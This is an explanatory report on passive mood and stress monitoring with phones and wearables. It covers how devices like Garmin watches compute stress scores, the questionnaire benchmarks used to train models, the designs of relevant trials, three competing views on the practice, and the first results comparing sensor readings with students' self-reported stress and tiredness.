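# Passive mood monitoring for mental health: the tools and the evidence on whether they improve wellbeing

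## How phones and wearables are used to read mood

Passive mood monitoring uses phones, watches, rings and similar devices to estimate a person's mood, stress or mental health without asking them. The devices record heart rate, movement, sleep, location, voice or phone use, and software makes the estimate from these records. Researchers call the wider practice of describing someone's behaviour and health from device data digital phenotyping. Companies sell passive monitoring to the public as a feature of fitness products. Clinics and research groups use it to follow people with depression, or with bipolar disorder, in which periods of depression alternate with periods of mania (abnormally raised mood and activity). Supporters hope it will detect problems early and bring help sooner. For that to happen, a sensor must detect the person's state, somebody must act on the reading, and the person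 must be better off as a result. People often treat these as one claim, but a device could detect the state without anyone acting on the reading or the person benefiting.

### A watch that reports stress

A woman is sitting at her desk when her Garmin smartwatch vibrates. The screen shows that her stress level is unusually high and suggests a breathing exercise, although she has entered nothing about how she feels.

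Garmin's *Stress Tracking* describes how the company's watches estimate stress. An optical sensor on the back of the watch follows the wearer's pulse, and software estimates stress on a scale from 0 to 100, mainly from heart rate and heart rate variability (HRV), the variation in the time between heartbeats. The autonomic nervous system, which runs the heart and digestion without conscious control, has a sympathetic branch that readies the body for action and a parasympathetic branch that governs rest and repair. At a score of about 25 the two are roughly in balance, and above it the sympathetic branch is dominant. Garmin's *Heart Rate Variability and Stress Level*, a page of the user manual, labels 26 to 50 as low stress, 51 to 75 as medium and 76 to 100 as high. The watch takes no stress reading during exercise, because a run would register as high stress.

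Garmin acknowledges that the score cannot show why the body is in this state. Pressure at work, an aggressive driver, a first date, excitement about a new job, too much caffeine and an oncoming illness can all raise it. So the woman at her desk may be dreading a meeting or looking forward to the evening. "Stress" on the watch means bodily activation, which is narrower than what most people mean by the word. How closely such scores match what wearers say they feel is covered later in this report.

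### From signal to score

Nearly all tools of this kind work the same way. A sensor produces a raw signal, and software computes a feature from it, meaning a single meaningful quantity such as hours of sleep. A model then converts one or more features into a score, which someone may or may not act on.

Raw signals are of little use until software processes them. The optical sensor records a trace of reflected light, and software finds the heartbeats in it and measures the gaps between them. A standard way to summarise HRV is to take the differences between neighbouring gaps, square them, average the squares and take the square root. If four successive gaps last 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds, the differences are 50, −60 and 50, and the result is about 54 milliseconds. Gaps of 700, 705, 698 and 702 milliseconds give about 5. The second heart is beating faster and far more evenly, as usually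 happens when parasympathetic activity falls. Garmin names heart rate and HRV as the main inputs to its score out of 100 but does not give the formula.

Phones supply a different set of features. In *Cross-Platform Availability of Smartphone Sensors for Depression Indication Systems*, Heider and colleagues (2025) examined nine earlier reviews and counted 19 streams of phone data that researchers had used to follow mental health, 16 from hardware and three from software. They point out that most of these streams are only stand-ins for something that accompanies depression, such as sleeping badly or seeing fewer people. The reviews mention these streams most often:

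| Phone data | What researchers estimate from it | Reviews mentioning it, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer (movement) | Physical activity, sleep | 9 |
| GPS | Mobility, daily rhythm | 9 |
| Light sensor | Sleep | 9 |
| Call and message logs | Social activity, mood, stress | 9 |
| Microphone | Social activity, sleep | 8 |
| Bluetooth | Social activity | 8 |
| Screen on and off | Sleep, stress, social activity | 8 |
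| App use | Social activity, mood | 8 |

Software can treat the place where a phone spends most nights as home and calculate the share of the day the phone stays there. It can also calculate location entropy, which measures how evenly a person spreads the day over different places. To do this, the software multiplies the share of time spent at each place by the natural logarithm of that share, adds up the results and drops the minus sign. Someone who spends 23 hours at home and one at a shop scores about 0.17, while someone who spends 14 hours at home, eight at work and two at a gym scores about 0.89. Software can also estimate sleep timing from when the screen last goes dark at night and first lights up in the morning, checking that the phone lay still in between.

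Each of these features relies on a guess about what the sensor data mean. A phone on a bedside table records the same data whether its owner is asleep or lying awake, and low entropy can result from depression, flu or a writing deadline. Research groups also make different guesses. Heider and colleagues found that some groups inferred sociability from voices and noise picked up by the microphone, while others used the number of nearby Bluetooth or Wi-Fi devices. Two apps that report "sociability" can therefore be measuring different things.

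The next step is to build a model that estimates mood from the sensor data. Researchers collect sensor data from a group of people and ask them how they feel over the same period, so that the model has examples with known answers. In a study by Booth and colleagues, one of 48 wearable studies reviewed in *Fusing Wearable Biosensors with Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Monitoring* (Kargarandehkordi, Li and colleagues, 2025), 606 people wore a Garmin wristband for 56 days and rated their stress on a five-point scale each day when prompted by text message. The researchers then fitted a model that used heart rate and movement to sort the ratings into two classes, and it was right 62% of the time. Such a model can then be used on new wearers who never answer a question.

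Garmin describes its stress score as an index of the nervous system's state, adjusted to each wearer's range. For this reason, it advises people to keep the watch on while they sleep, when stress is usually lowest. The score doesn't estimate a questionnaire result, so its accuracy can't be judged against one.

### Questionnaires as the yardstick

Two of the most common sources of known answers in depression research are versions of the Patient Health Questionnaire. The PHQ-9 asks how often, over the past two weeks, someone has had each of nine problems, including low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep, tiredness and thoughts of being better off dead. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals run from 0 to 27, with higher scores meaning worse symptoms. The PHQ-8 leaves out the question on suicidal thoughts and runs from 0 to 24. Researchers often choose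 it when nobody will be available to respond to an alarming answer. The PHQ-2 asks only about low mood and loss of interest.

People can struggle to remember two weeks accurately, and their answers depend partly on how they feel on the day they are asked. Ecological momentary assessment (EMA) gets around this by having the phone ask a few short questions about the present moment, several times a day, during ordinary life. This gives a much finer record but interrupts people often. Some projects combine scales, such as the MENTINA trial, for which Heider and colleagues did their groundwork. Its participants spend a year using an app that records phone sensor data in the background, and they complete the PHQ-2 every day and the PHQ-9 every two weeks.

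All of these are self-report, which limits any model that researchers fit to them. If *x* is a person's sensor features and *y* is their questionnaire score, researchers usually choose the function *f* that minimizes the average of (*y* − *f*(*x*))² over the people in the data. With unlimited data, the best *f*(*x*) is the average questionnaire score among people whose features are *x*. The model's target is therefore the answer people would give, and their actual mood affects that target only through their answers.

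Random errors in the answers used to fit a model largely cancel over thousands of answers, so a well-fitted model may give a steadier figure than any one completed form, but any consistent bias remains. If the people in the sample habitually understate low mood by two points, the model will understate it by two points for everyone who uses the product.

Most of the models reviewed by Kargarandehkordi and colleagues used self-reports as the correct answers to predict, and the studies reviewed by Rahimi, Abrishamifar and colleagues (2026) in *Sensor‐Equipped Digital Technologies for Monitoring and Detecting Depressive Disorders* relied heavily on the PHQ and similar scales. The sensor signal may be objective, but a score based on questionnaires still depends on people's subjective answers. This undermines the first group's hope that wearables will provide "objective quantitative benchmarks"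 for mental health, and the second group's aim of finding something more objective than questionnaires and interviews. The benefit these models can offer is an estimate for days when nobody filled in a form. To show that sensors add something beyond self-report, researchers would have to use them to predict an event outside the questionnaire, such as a hospital admission, better than the questionnaire alone does.

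In laboratory studies, researchers put volunteers through a task that reliably causes stress, such as mental arithmetic, public speaking or holding a hand in cold water, and label data from the task "stressed" and data from rest "not stressed". Some measure cortisol, a stress hormone, in saliva. These labels do not depend on people judging their own stress accurately, but an arithmetic test is a poor substitute for a bad month at work, and the samples are often tiny. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* (Sathyanarayana, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of stress detection in students. Half of them (67) used the same public dataset, which has only 15 participants, 12 men and three women. High accuracy on such a small group is weak evidence that a method will work for other people.

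### Emotion, mood and depression are different targets

In the marketing of these products, "mood" can mean any of three things, which last for very different lengths of time. An emotion, such as a jolt of anger at a rude email, passes in minutes. A mood lasts several days and often has no single cause. A depressive episode is a clinical diagnosis that requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, for most of a period of at least two weeks, with real distress or difficulty in functioning.

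A person's emotion at one moment doesn't show whether they are depressed, since someone in a depressive episode can laugh at dinner and a healthy person can have a wretched afternoon. Heart rate and heart rate variability (HRV) shift within a minute, which suits them to tracking emotion. Changes in sleep timing or time at home show up only over days or weeks, so they suit mood or depression better. The labels used to test models also cover different periods. One laboratory study in Kargarandehkordi and colleagues' review labelled stretches of three minutes per task, Booth and colleagues labelled days, and a PHQ-9 score covers two weeks. Good results against one kind of label don't show that a model would do well against the others, so when a company cites evidence for its mood feature, it matters how long a period each label covered.

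Researchers keep trying to infer depressive episodes from momentary and daily measurements because an episode is partly made up of bad days, and bad days of bad moments. But adding up these measurements is not simple, because loss of interest may appear as an absence of strong emotion. A stress score that stays low all week is as consistent with numbness as with calm.

### The kinds of tool

Consumer wearables are the most familiar kind. They include Garmin's watches and Samsung's Galaxy Watch and Galaxy Ring. Samsung's devices let people check their stress level in the Samsung Health app and follow guided breathing exercises, according to a support page the company updated in July 2026. The Oura ring tracks sleep, stress and recovery, according to Quartz (2026). Recovery scores estimate how rested the body is, using much the same signals as stress scores. Makers generally sell these features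 as wellness aids, not medical devices, a legal distinction that greatly affects what they have to prove. Usually only the wearer sees the score and decides whether to act on it.

In clinic systems, someone other than the patient also follows the data. *Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions* (Astill Wright, Shajan and colleagues, 2026) describes two Danish trials that used one such system, supplied by the Danish company Monsenso, with bipolar patients. Patients entered their mood, sleep, medication, irritability, alcohol use and other information every day, while the phone recorded steps, location, phone use and social activity. The system graphed the patients' entries, and a study nurse reviewed the data and contacted anyone who showed signs of getting worse. Because the system combined the nurse, the daily questions and the sensors, a trial of it cannot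 show what the sensors contributed.

Other apps add advice. Their software uses the person's own data to choose a brief suggestion, called a micro-intervention, and sends it to the phone or watch. The breathing prompt on the Garmin watch is about the simplest version on sale, with one trigger and one suggestion. Wearers can switch it on under the name Relax Reminder, according to Garmin's *Heart Rate and Stress Settings*. Research versions do more. Rahimi and colleagues mention a trial with heart failure patients in which an app used step counts and activity goals to cut sitting time and depressive symptoms. Many mental health apps in their review delivered cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment, and recorded only how much people used the app. Those apps are a different type, because sensor data doesn't change their advice.

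Voice tests use software to measure features of speech such as pitch, loudness, pace and the length of pauses, on the theory that depressed people tend to speak more slowly and flatly. Rahimi and colleagues include a study of 40 people over 14 days, in which researchers recorded speech remotely and compared it with scores on a depression scale. These tests are only partly passive, because a person who has to read a sentence into the phone knows they are being tested and may sound different as a result. An app that listened to ordinary phone calls would avoid that problem but raise a much larger one about consent.

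The newest kind of tool is the general AI assistant with access to wearable data. Since July 2026, users in the United States can connect their medical records and Apple Health, the iPhone's store of health data, to ChatGPT (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Google replaced the Fitbit app in 2026 with Google Health, which includes an AI Health Coach. *I've used Google Health for 2 months* (Bhatia, 2026) reports that the app is supposed to serve all of the company's trackers and watches. A language model can write a paragraph about a week of sleep and heart rate figures without computing a mood score, so there may be no number to check against a questionnaire. Researchers at the University of Ottawa have built an assistant, UbiMyTherapist, that also starts conversations itself. *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds* (Popa, 2026) describes a study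 of it with 24 people.

In this report, passive monitoring requires passive data, so the term excludes apps that only ask users to log a mood. Astill Wright and colleagues define passive data as data the technology records automatically, and active data as data users enter about their own state. They use "mood monitoring" more broadly, for any regular recording of one's own mood, including with pen and paper. A mood diary contains only active data. It may help or harm its user, but it involves no inference, so it cannot produce a wrong reading of the user's state in the way a stress score can.

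Many products combine passive sensing with self-report. Google computed a stress management score in the Fitbit app from heart rate, sleep and activity, and invited users to record how stressed they had felt alongside it. Astill Wright and colleagues describe a subtler combination, in which a change in the passive data, such as a sharp drop in movement, triggers a question to the user. This approach has much to recommend it, because users still report their own mood and a drop in step count doesn't have to be interpreted as despair.

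### How many people use them

Ownership figures are easy to find for single companies, but they are weak evidence of how much people use mood features. Oura offers the clearest recent case because its September 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, *Form S-1* (2026), replaced earlier estimates with audited figures. Drawing on that filing, The5krunner's *Oura IPO* (2026) reports 5.0 million members at the end of June 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, and sales of 3.6 million rings in twelve months. Fierce Healthcare's *Smart ring maker Oura files to go public* specifies that these are paying members. The rings made up only about 2% of the wearables shipped worldwide, which puts total shipments on the order of 180 million devices a year. Many of those devices will have a stress or sleep feature that the owner never opens.

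The figures for people with a diagnosis cover apps and come mostly from surveys. Astill Wright and colleagues cite a survey in which 41.6% of people with bipolar disorder said they used a self-management app for mood or sleep. They also note that more than half of mental health apps include some tracking of mood or behaviour, mostly through active logging. Tracking is thus already common among the people for whom a relapse matters most, and sensors would add to a practice that patients took up on their own.

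### How trials measure benefit

Researchers test whether a tool improves mental health by running a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to use the tool or to a comparison group. Random assignment makes the groups roughly similar in how ill people are and how much they expect the tool to help, so a sizeable difference at the end is probably due to the tool. Without such a trial, a company could point to users who improved while wearing its ring, but many of them would have improved anyway, because people tend to start using these tools when they are at their worst.

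The comparison is often usual care, meaning whatever treatment people would have had without the tool, which can range from almost nothing to a great deal. In the Danish trials, patients were already attending a specialist mood disorder service, so the tool had to improve on that care. One trial in Astill Wright and colleagues' review, by Gliddon and colleagues, instead gave its comparison group an online discussion forum, which controls for some of the effect of receiving attention.

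Trials use different depression scales, so their raw results can't be combined directly. The Danish group used the Hamilton scale, Gliddon and colleagues used the Montgomery-Åsberg scale, and others use the PHQ-9. The standardised mean difference (SMD) makes their results comparable by dividing the difference between the two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average.

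Suppose a trial gives 100 people with depression a monitoring app and another 100 usual care. After three months, the app group averages 11.0 on the PHQ-9 and the usual care group 12.5, with a standard deviation of 5 in both groups. The SMD is (11.0 − 12.5) / 5 = −0.3. The minus sign means fewer symptoms with the app. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so this is a small effect. If scores follow a bell curve, about 62 of the 100 people with the app score better than the average person without it, compared with 50 if the app had no effect.

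The SMD is hard to interpret without its margin of error. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around −0.3 runs from about −0.58 to −0.02, which only just excludes no effect. With 50 in each group, it would run from about −0.70 to 0.09, and the same average benefit would look unproven. The SMD also depends on who enters the trial. If the researchers had recruited only people with similar scores, so that the standard deviation was 3, the same 1.5-point gap would have given an SMD of −0.5, which is conventionally labelled a medium effect.

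## Three views of passive mood monitoring

People who study and build these tools disagree about what passive monitoring is for. Some want it on as many phones and watches as possible, to catch problems early. Many clinical researchers want to limit it to treatment, where a patient and a clinician use the sensor data together. Critics who work on the design and ethics of computing object to software inferring feelings at all. One person can hold more than one of these views. For example, Tanzeem Choudhury, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, co-wrote a 2022 paper on Cue, an app that turns phone data into advice, and in a 2024 paper she and her co-authors urged researchers to look beyond detecting illness.

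### Monitor widely

A patient with depression may go weeks between appointments, and the clinician learns about those weeks mostly from what the patient remembers and is willing to mention. In *Personalized digital intervention for depression based on social rhythm principles*, the paper on Cue, Frank, Wallace and colleagues (2022), some of whom worked for the company HealthRhythms, point out that clinicians have only ever had occasional questionnaires and ratings to go on. They believe that phones end this dependence by allowing "continuous, objective, ecologically valid measurement", where "ecologically valid" means reflecting ordinary life instead of an hour in a clinic. Justin Baker, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, made a similar case in the summary of a talk listed by the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health (2026). He wrote that psychiatry has long lacked reliable numbers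 and relied on clinicians' impressions, and he wants to combine several streams of sensor data into a profile of each patient that changes over time and need not match any fixed diagnosis.

Patients may also misremember what happened between appointments. Adler, Yang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 mental health clinicians for *Beyond Detection*, and several had seen questionnaires give misleading results. One said that a 12-year-old who answers on a bad day can seem to need an intensive programme. Another had a patient who reported no suicidal thoughts when a research assistant gave the questionnaire, then disclosed them when the clinician gave the same one. Supporters call passive measures such as step counts "objective" largely because the results do not depend on who is asking.

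Asking people about their mood more often would shorten the period they have to remember, but answering takes effort, and they may have little energy to spare. *PULSE* (Barnes, 2026) uses the term "diary paradox" to mean that a person's own report may be missing at some moments when support would be useful. Barnes works with cancer survivors, who have raised rates of depression and anxiety. In the PULSE system, a language model uses eight purpose-built tools to search the phone's sensor data, compare current behaviour with the person's usual pattern, and look up past cases whose outcome is known. It then predicts, with or without a current diary entry, whether the person wants help with their emotions and is available to receive it.

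Chatbots have the same weakness, because the user has to reach out first. Popa notes that this can be hard for someone who is stressed or can't put their feelings into words. The Ottawa group behind UbiMyTherapist wants to remove that step and offer support "before you even thought to ask", according to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa researchers build mental health assistant powered by AI*. The prototype keeps a profile of each user, which the group calls a digital twin. It combines medical history, a database of clinical psychology and a current estimate of emotional state from heart rate variability, speech or text. Karim Alghoul, who led the research, and his colleagues plan to add live prompts triggered by smartwatch readings. They hope to reach people who go without care because of cost, stigma or a shortage of therapists, and they present the assistant as an extension of therapy,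 not a replacement for it.

Some proactive tools would only point the person towards help. At Viva Bem, a Brazilian research centre funded by Samsung and the São Paulo research foundation FAPESP, researchers are developing a watch meant to sense anxiety before the wearer notices it. *Smartwatch detects anxiety and stress in real time* (Alisson, 2026) reports that the watch would respond to repeated episodes by recommending a specialist. The design addresses the tendency of many people to seek help only once their symptoms are severe, which the review *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning* gives as a reason for continuous monitoring. The review cites World Health Organization figures of 322 million people with depression and 264 million with anxiety, many of them without timely diagnosis or treatment. At that scale, the cost per person matters. Frank and colleagues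 credit digital treatments with "limitless, low-cost scalability", since an app costs little to offer to one more person who already owns a phone.

The case for wide monitoring is a chain with four links:

1. The person's behaviour or physiology changes early, before anyone would seek help.
2. Sensors record the change, and software recognises it.
3. Someone acts on it, whether the person, a clinician or an app.
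4. The person does better than they would have done otherwise.

Cue is based on the theory that irregular daily routines help to bring on mood disorders and keep them going, while regular routines help people recover and stay well. The early change to watch for is therefore a loss of regularity, for instance in waking times, which a phone can record without asking the patient. Cue uses the data to work out the patient's state over the previous three or four days. Every two or three days the phone delivers a suggestion that takes a minute or less to read. Someone who gets up on time all week but sleeps in at weekends might get a suggestion to meet a friend for coffee at eight on Saturday and Sunday. If the theory is right, steadier waking times should improve the person's mood. In the randomised trial of Cue, Ellen Frank and a colleague wrote the suggestions themselves. The researchers accept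 that this would never work at large scale, and they have begun to build software to generate the advice.

Losses at each step of monitoring multiply. As an invented example, suppose that 80 of 100 coming depressive episodes produce an early change in behaviour, and that software recognises 70% of those changes. Someone acts in time on half of the alerts, and the action helps half of the people it reaches. Monitoring then helps with 14 of the 100 episodes. Perfect software would raise that to 20, while acting in time on every alert would raise it to 28, so a better response may do more good than better detection. Supporters of wide monitoring could reply that 14 in 100 is still a great many people if the tool runs on millions of phones and most of those people would otherwise have had no help.

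In *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management*, Dongre, Neupane and colleagues (2026) showed 15 mental health experts EmBot, an app in which a stress reading from a wearable leads to a conversation with a chatbot. The user first confirms, rejects or explains the reading. The researchers simulated the readings, so the interviews did not test the detector's accuracy. One expert liked that "the chatbot is reaching out to you because it thinks you're stressed". Others wanted the app to explain what had triggered it and to limit the number of alerts. The experts also warned that users might give a chatbot with access to their body's signals more authority than an ordinary one, and take its remarks for clinical advice. The chatbot's wording is also difficult, because stating flatly that the user is stressed may misrepresent an ambiguous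 signal, while hedging everything makes the message of little use.

### Use sensors only inside treatment

Many clinical researchers think sensor data become useful when someone already has a question the data can help answer. Adler and colleagues contrast detection, which uses a model to pick out the people in a population who have a disorder or symptom, with "actionable sensing", in which clinicians and patients look at passive data alongside questionnaires and interviews to decide what to do next. The team includes David Mohr, a Northwestern University psychologist who was already publishing on phone sensing for depression in 2011. They start from the observation that depression models tended to do well in small groups of similar people, such as students at one university, and much worse in large, mixed samples.

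They suspect the diagnosis itself is the problem. A diagnosis of depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, and 227 combinations qualify. Two people with the same diagnosis may have only one symptom in common. Fried and Nesse, whose study Adler and colleagues cite, counted more than 1,030 different symptom profiles among 3,703 people with depression, and the most common profile accounted for only 1.8% of them. One person with depression may spend ten hours in bed, while another may be on their phone at three in the morning. A single model fitted to both has to average opposite patterns.

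People also differ in what they report. Two patients may start going out less by the same amount, and only one of them may regard it as a symptom. The model is trained to predict their questionnaire answers, so a better sensor wouldn't help determine which of them is depressed. Using clinicians' diagnoses instead might not solve the problem. Adler and colleagues cite field trials of diagnostic criteria in which the reliability of diagnosis was questionable or unacceptable for nine of 23 disorders. Comparisons within one person are safer, because the way people answer is likely to vary less over time than it does between two people.

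The clinicians they interviewed gave examples of how the data could help. One was treating a seven-year-old who insisted that she stayed in bed all night, although her mother said she was always tired. A movement sensor on the girl's wrist showed that she was awake, and it turned out she was playing with the dogs. The clinician asked the mother to take the dogs out of the room, and two weeks later the girl was sleeping well. The sensor data settled a factual disagreement between mother and daughter without anyone having to infer a mood, and the clinician knew what to do with the answer.

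In other cases the data would only give clinicians a reason to ask a question. A clinician who sees that a patient gets up 20 times a night can't tell from the record whether the cause is anxiety or an enlarged prostate, but can ask about it. Another clinician wanted sleep data for patients with bipolar disorder, whose treatment often involves keeping to regular bedtimes. Others would use step counts to see whether someone with depression was becoming more active during treatment.

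Adler and colleagues showed a further 20 clinicians the records of four real patients to see how they interpreted data that don't fit expectations. Two patients' depression scores rose along with time spent at home or phone use at night, as earlier research would predict. The other two patients' scores improved while time at home or night-time phone use went up. A detection model that relied on the usual pattern would get those two patients wrong. A clinician could ask them what had changed, and might hear about a new job done from home or a new partner in another time zone. Adler and colleagues conclude that passive data can't be used properly in care without this sort of context.

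John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, helped to build its Digital Clinic on this principle. The clinic offers an eight-week online programme, mainly for adults with mild to moderate anxiety or depression. Clinicians provide therapy in ordinary sessions and review data from the clinic's app at each one, according to the Division of Digital Psychiatry's *What is the Digital Clinic?*. Torous (2026) explains in *Integrating Data Visualizations Into Digital Mental Health Care* that a phone can generate nearly a million data points per patient per day, and that health systems have struggled to use even simple daily questions. The clinic therefore condenses the data into a few charts. A "Digital Navigator", a trained staff member who does not provide therapy, goes through them with the patient for half an hour each week. Torous describes the charts as "communication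 tools that support collaborative decision-making rather than standalone interventions".

His example is a postgraduate student in his late twenties with anxiety. In the second week, the student's charts showed that he tended to be more anxious on days when he walked less. He agreed and said he felt worse when he stayed indoors or skipped exercise. In the fourth week, he tended to have more difficulty functioning when he spent more time at home, but he had been ill, and he and the navigator attributed the pattern to days spent recovering. When patient and navigator disagree about what a chart means, the clinic gives priority to the patient's account. Patients can also ask the navigator to pause particular kinds of data collection without giving up therapy.

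Navigators at the clinic normally alert the clinician when a patient's weekly depression or anxiety questionnaire score rises by about three points or more. The sensor data mostly help to explain the rise afterwards. This practice is consistent with a 2026 review, *Digital and Immersive Technologies for Rehabilitation in Complex Psychosis*, which concludes that digital phenotyping "should not currently be considered a validated early-warning system for relapse in psychosis", because most models rest on associations found in exploratory or pilot studies. In *A Paradigm Shift in Progress*, Torous and Cipriani (2025) make a similar argument about generative AI in mental health care. They expect the technology to keep improving, but argue that wellness products won't become psychiatric tools without clinical research and integration into care.

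These researchers still support collecting data widely. Mohr also co-authored *Advancing digital sensing in mental health research* (Akre, Seok and colleagues, 2024), which argues that phones and wearables could transform research by following large numbers of people over time. Adler and colleagues call their approach "an alternative to but not a replacement for detection research". Even Cue belongs partly to this tradition, since the patients in its trial were already in outpatient care and the app came with a dashboard for clinicians. The main difference is who interprets the data. Cue's patients received a suggestion based on their data, while Torous's patients discuss the data with someone before anyone decides what it means.

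Monitoring inside treatment doesn't reach people who have never seen a clinician, because they have no navigator. These are the people wide monitoring is supposed to find.

### Do not infer emotion automatically

Some critics think that recognising emotions from sensor data is a mistake in principle. *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Stark and Hoey, 2021) gives the fullest version of this argument. Luke Stark studies the social effects of technology, and Jesse Hoey is a computer scientist who has worked on emotionally aware technology for people with dementia, so they don't oppose the whole field. Their argument starts from the disagreement among philosophers and psychologists about what an emotion is, since whether a watch could detect one depends on who is right.

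One tradition treats emotions as drives that prepare the body to act. Its best-known version is basic emotion theory, which the psychologist Paul Ekman developed from the work of his teacher Silvan Tomkins. Ekman proposed that each basic emotion, such as fear or anger, should have its own pattern of changes in the face and autonomic nervous system. If he was right, a good enough sensor could in principle tell fear from anger. Another tradition treats emotions as judgements about something. A person may be afraid of a dog or an exam result, for example, and a pulse sensor can't record which. A third tradition treats an emotion as above all an experience, which only the person having it can observe. The nineteenth-century psychologist William James held a version of this view that is more favourable to sensors, because he thought the experience consisted in noticing changes in one's own body.

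More recent theories mix these ideas. The psychologists Lisa Feldman Barrett and James Russell argue that the body produces a general state, and that an emotion emerges when the person interprets that state in a particular situation. On this account, a racing heart alone can't distinguish dread from delight. Stark and Hoey observe that most commercial emotion software still relies on theories of the first sort, especially basic emotion theory. That theory suits engineers because it assumes that everyone's emotions leave regular traces that software can read.

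Even if fear always raised the pulse, a raised pulse would not have to mean fear, as Garmin's list of things that raise its stress score shows. Software can identify an emotion only from a signal that appears with that emotion and seldom without it. Barrett, Ralph Adolphs and other colleagues made this case about faces in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), concluding that when facial movements do express emotion, they are "considerably more variable and dependent on context than the common view allows". *Faces and bodies in emotion recognition*, a 2026 review of how people read one another's feelings, likewise cautions that visible movements of the face and body "do not necessarily provide direct evidence of the emotion experienced by the individual".

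A watch doesn't record faces or gestures, so these reviews don't apply to it directly. Critics can still argue that a pulse is a poorer clue than a face, because an onlooker can usually see what a face is reacting to. The phone data that researchers use to study longer-lasting states has the same problem. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a 2026 review, describes continuous monitoring as promising but warns that the behaviour a phone records is "not inherently psychiatric".

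An older view in computing is that emotion software should help people interpret their own and one another's feelings, without doing it for them. Kirsten Boehner and colleagues argued for this in *How Emotion is Made and Measured* (2007). They criticised engineers for treating emotion as information inside a person that a sensor can pick up and a program can label. They thought emotion took shape between people and within a culture, so a label computed without that setting left out much of what the emotion was. *Tensions of Data-Driven Reflection* (Howell, Devendorf and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to a shirt called Ripple, whose pinstripes change colour when the wearer's skin conductance jumps, which can happen with excitement of any kind. The shirt does not name emotions, and the wearer can trigger or cancel the colour change by squeezing a button. The designers made the display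 vague so that wearers would feel free to doubt it, but in practice few did.

Howell and colleagues ask what should happen when data suggest a feeling that the person finds surprising or wrong. They wanted to give people "the final say on their own feelings". Manufacturers have sometimes promised the reverse. In *Emotional Biosensing*, Howell, Chuang and colleagues (2018) quote an advertisement for the Microsoft Band, a fitness wristband: "This device can know me better than I know myself". They accept that such products help some people, and that the makers of one emotion-sensing wristband hoped to reduce stigma and make therapy cheaper. But they worry about who gets to say what someone feels. They also object that prompting a breathing exercise after every stress reading treats stress as the wearer's own problem to manage, even where it comes from poverty or discrimination, and they wonder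 how people would react to the same prompt during a family emergency.

Stark and Hoey add that measuring a feeling can change it. People often adjust themselves to a number they think is objective, even when it is partial and detached from their own experience. A man who felt fine until his watch showed 80 may decide that he must be stressed, and may come to trust the watch over himself. In this way, a technology company's idea of emotion can gradually replace the user's own. Stark and Hoey compare the more ambitious emotion software to physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from appearance.

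Passive monitoring also raises a privacy objection, which applies even when the software is accurate. People can usually keep a feeling private by saying nothing, but passive monitoring records it anyway. Stark and Hoey regard emotional data as about as sensitive as the medical records that American law protects, although companies rarely treat the two alike. Most people in interviews they cite were uncomfortable with software that recognises emotion. Better sensors would reduce false readings but expose more of what people had chosen not to tell anyone.

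Stark and Hoey's objection is weaker against tools that make no claim about feelings. A chart can show that someone slept five hours and leave them to decide what that means, and an app can detect a drop in movement and prompt them to say how things are going. But Stark and Hoey extend their criticism to digital phenotyping because, they argue, researchers in that field tend to equate patterns of behaviour with inner states.

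### Where the views divide

Supporters of wide monitoring need a model that is accurate for people it wasn't trained on, because there is usually nobody to correct it. In a clinic, a rough measure may be good enough if it changes when the patient's mood does, because the patient and clinician check it against what actually happened. Critics of emotion inference treat wearers as the final authority on their own feelings, so they take a mismatch between a watch's reading and the wearer's account as evidence that the watch is wrong.

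Even if everyone agreed on how accurate passive monitoring is, they would still disagree about its benefit. Monitoring many people could be worthwhile if it helped each of them a little at very low cost. Clinical researchers hope for a larger benefit from a service like Torous's, but there, as in the Danish trials, patients get an attentive person along with the sensors, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two.

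People also disagree about how a mood reading affects the person who receives it. Supporters of wide monitoring see it as a prompt to look after oneself. In treatment, it gives the patient and clinician something to talk about. Stark and Hoey fear that such readings will teach people what to feel.

People's views on errors depend on whether they think missed depression or false alarms are worse. Someone who worries most about undetected depression will accept many unnecessary breathing exercises. The experts who tried EmBot worried instead that false alarms would wear users out or that users would believe them.

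The strongest argument for wide monitoring is that it could reach people who would never book an appointment. That argument is weaker if those people can't afford the devices or don't want their mood monitored.

Finally, the views differ on who bears the burden of proof. Stark and Hoey want regulators to flag every system that handles emotional data for closer scrutiny, "irrespective of the context of use". The 2026 review of technology for psychosis recommends large studies in real-world conditions before digital phenotyping enters routine care. Supporters of wide monitoring can answer that people are going without treatment now, and that waiting for proof also does harm.

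## How well sensor data match what people feel

Researchers can test whether people feel the way a device indicates. The match is very poor for stress at a given moment and better for sleep. For depression over several weeks, sensor data provide some information, but models that did well in one group of people have often done little better than guessing in another.

### Stress from hour to hour

*Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) compared students' own ratings of how they felt with readings from a Garmin Vivosmart 4 watch over 85 days. The students attended Dutch institutions and were taking part in WARN-D, a research project that aims to give students early warning of depression. Four times a day, they rated the statement "I feel stressed right now" from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"), and did the same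 for tiredness. Each morning they rated how well they had slept. The researchers averaged the watch's scores over the half hour around each prompt. They looked at how each student's readings changed as that student's own ratings rose and fell, so people who always give high ratings could not distort the result.

The researchers had data from 1,193 students and, for each comparison, kept those with enough valid answers and readings. For tiredness, they used Body Battery, Garmin's 0-to-100 estimate of the wearer's remaining energy.

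| Students' rating | Watch reading | Students | Change in the reading when the rating rises one point | Standardised link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | Stress score, 0 to 100 | 730 | 0.49 points higher | 0.026 |
| Tiredness | Body Battery, 0 to 100 | 781 | 1.55 points lower | −0.082 |
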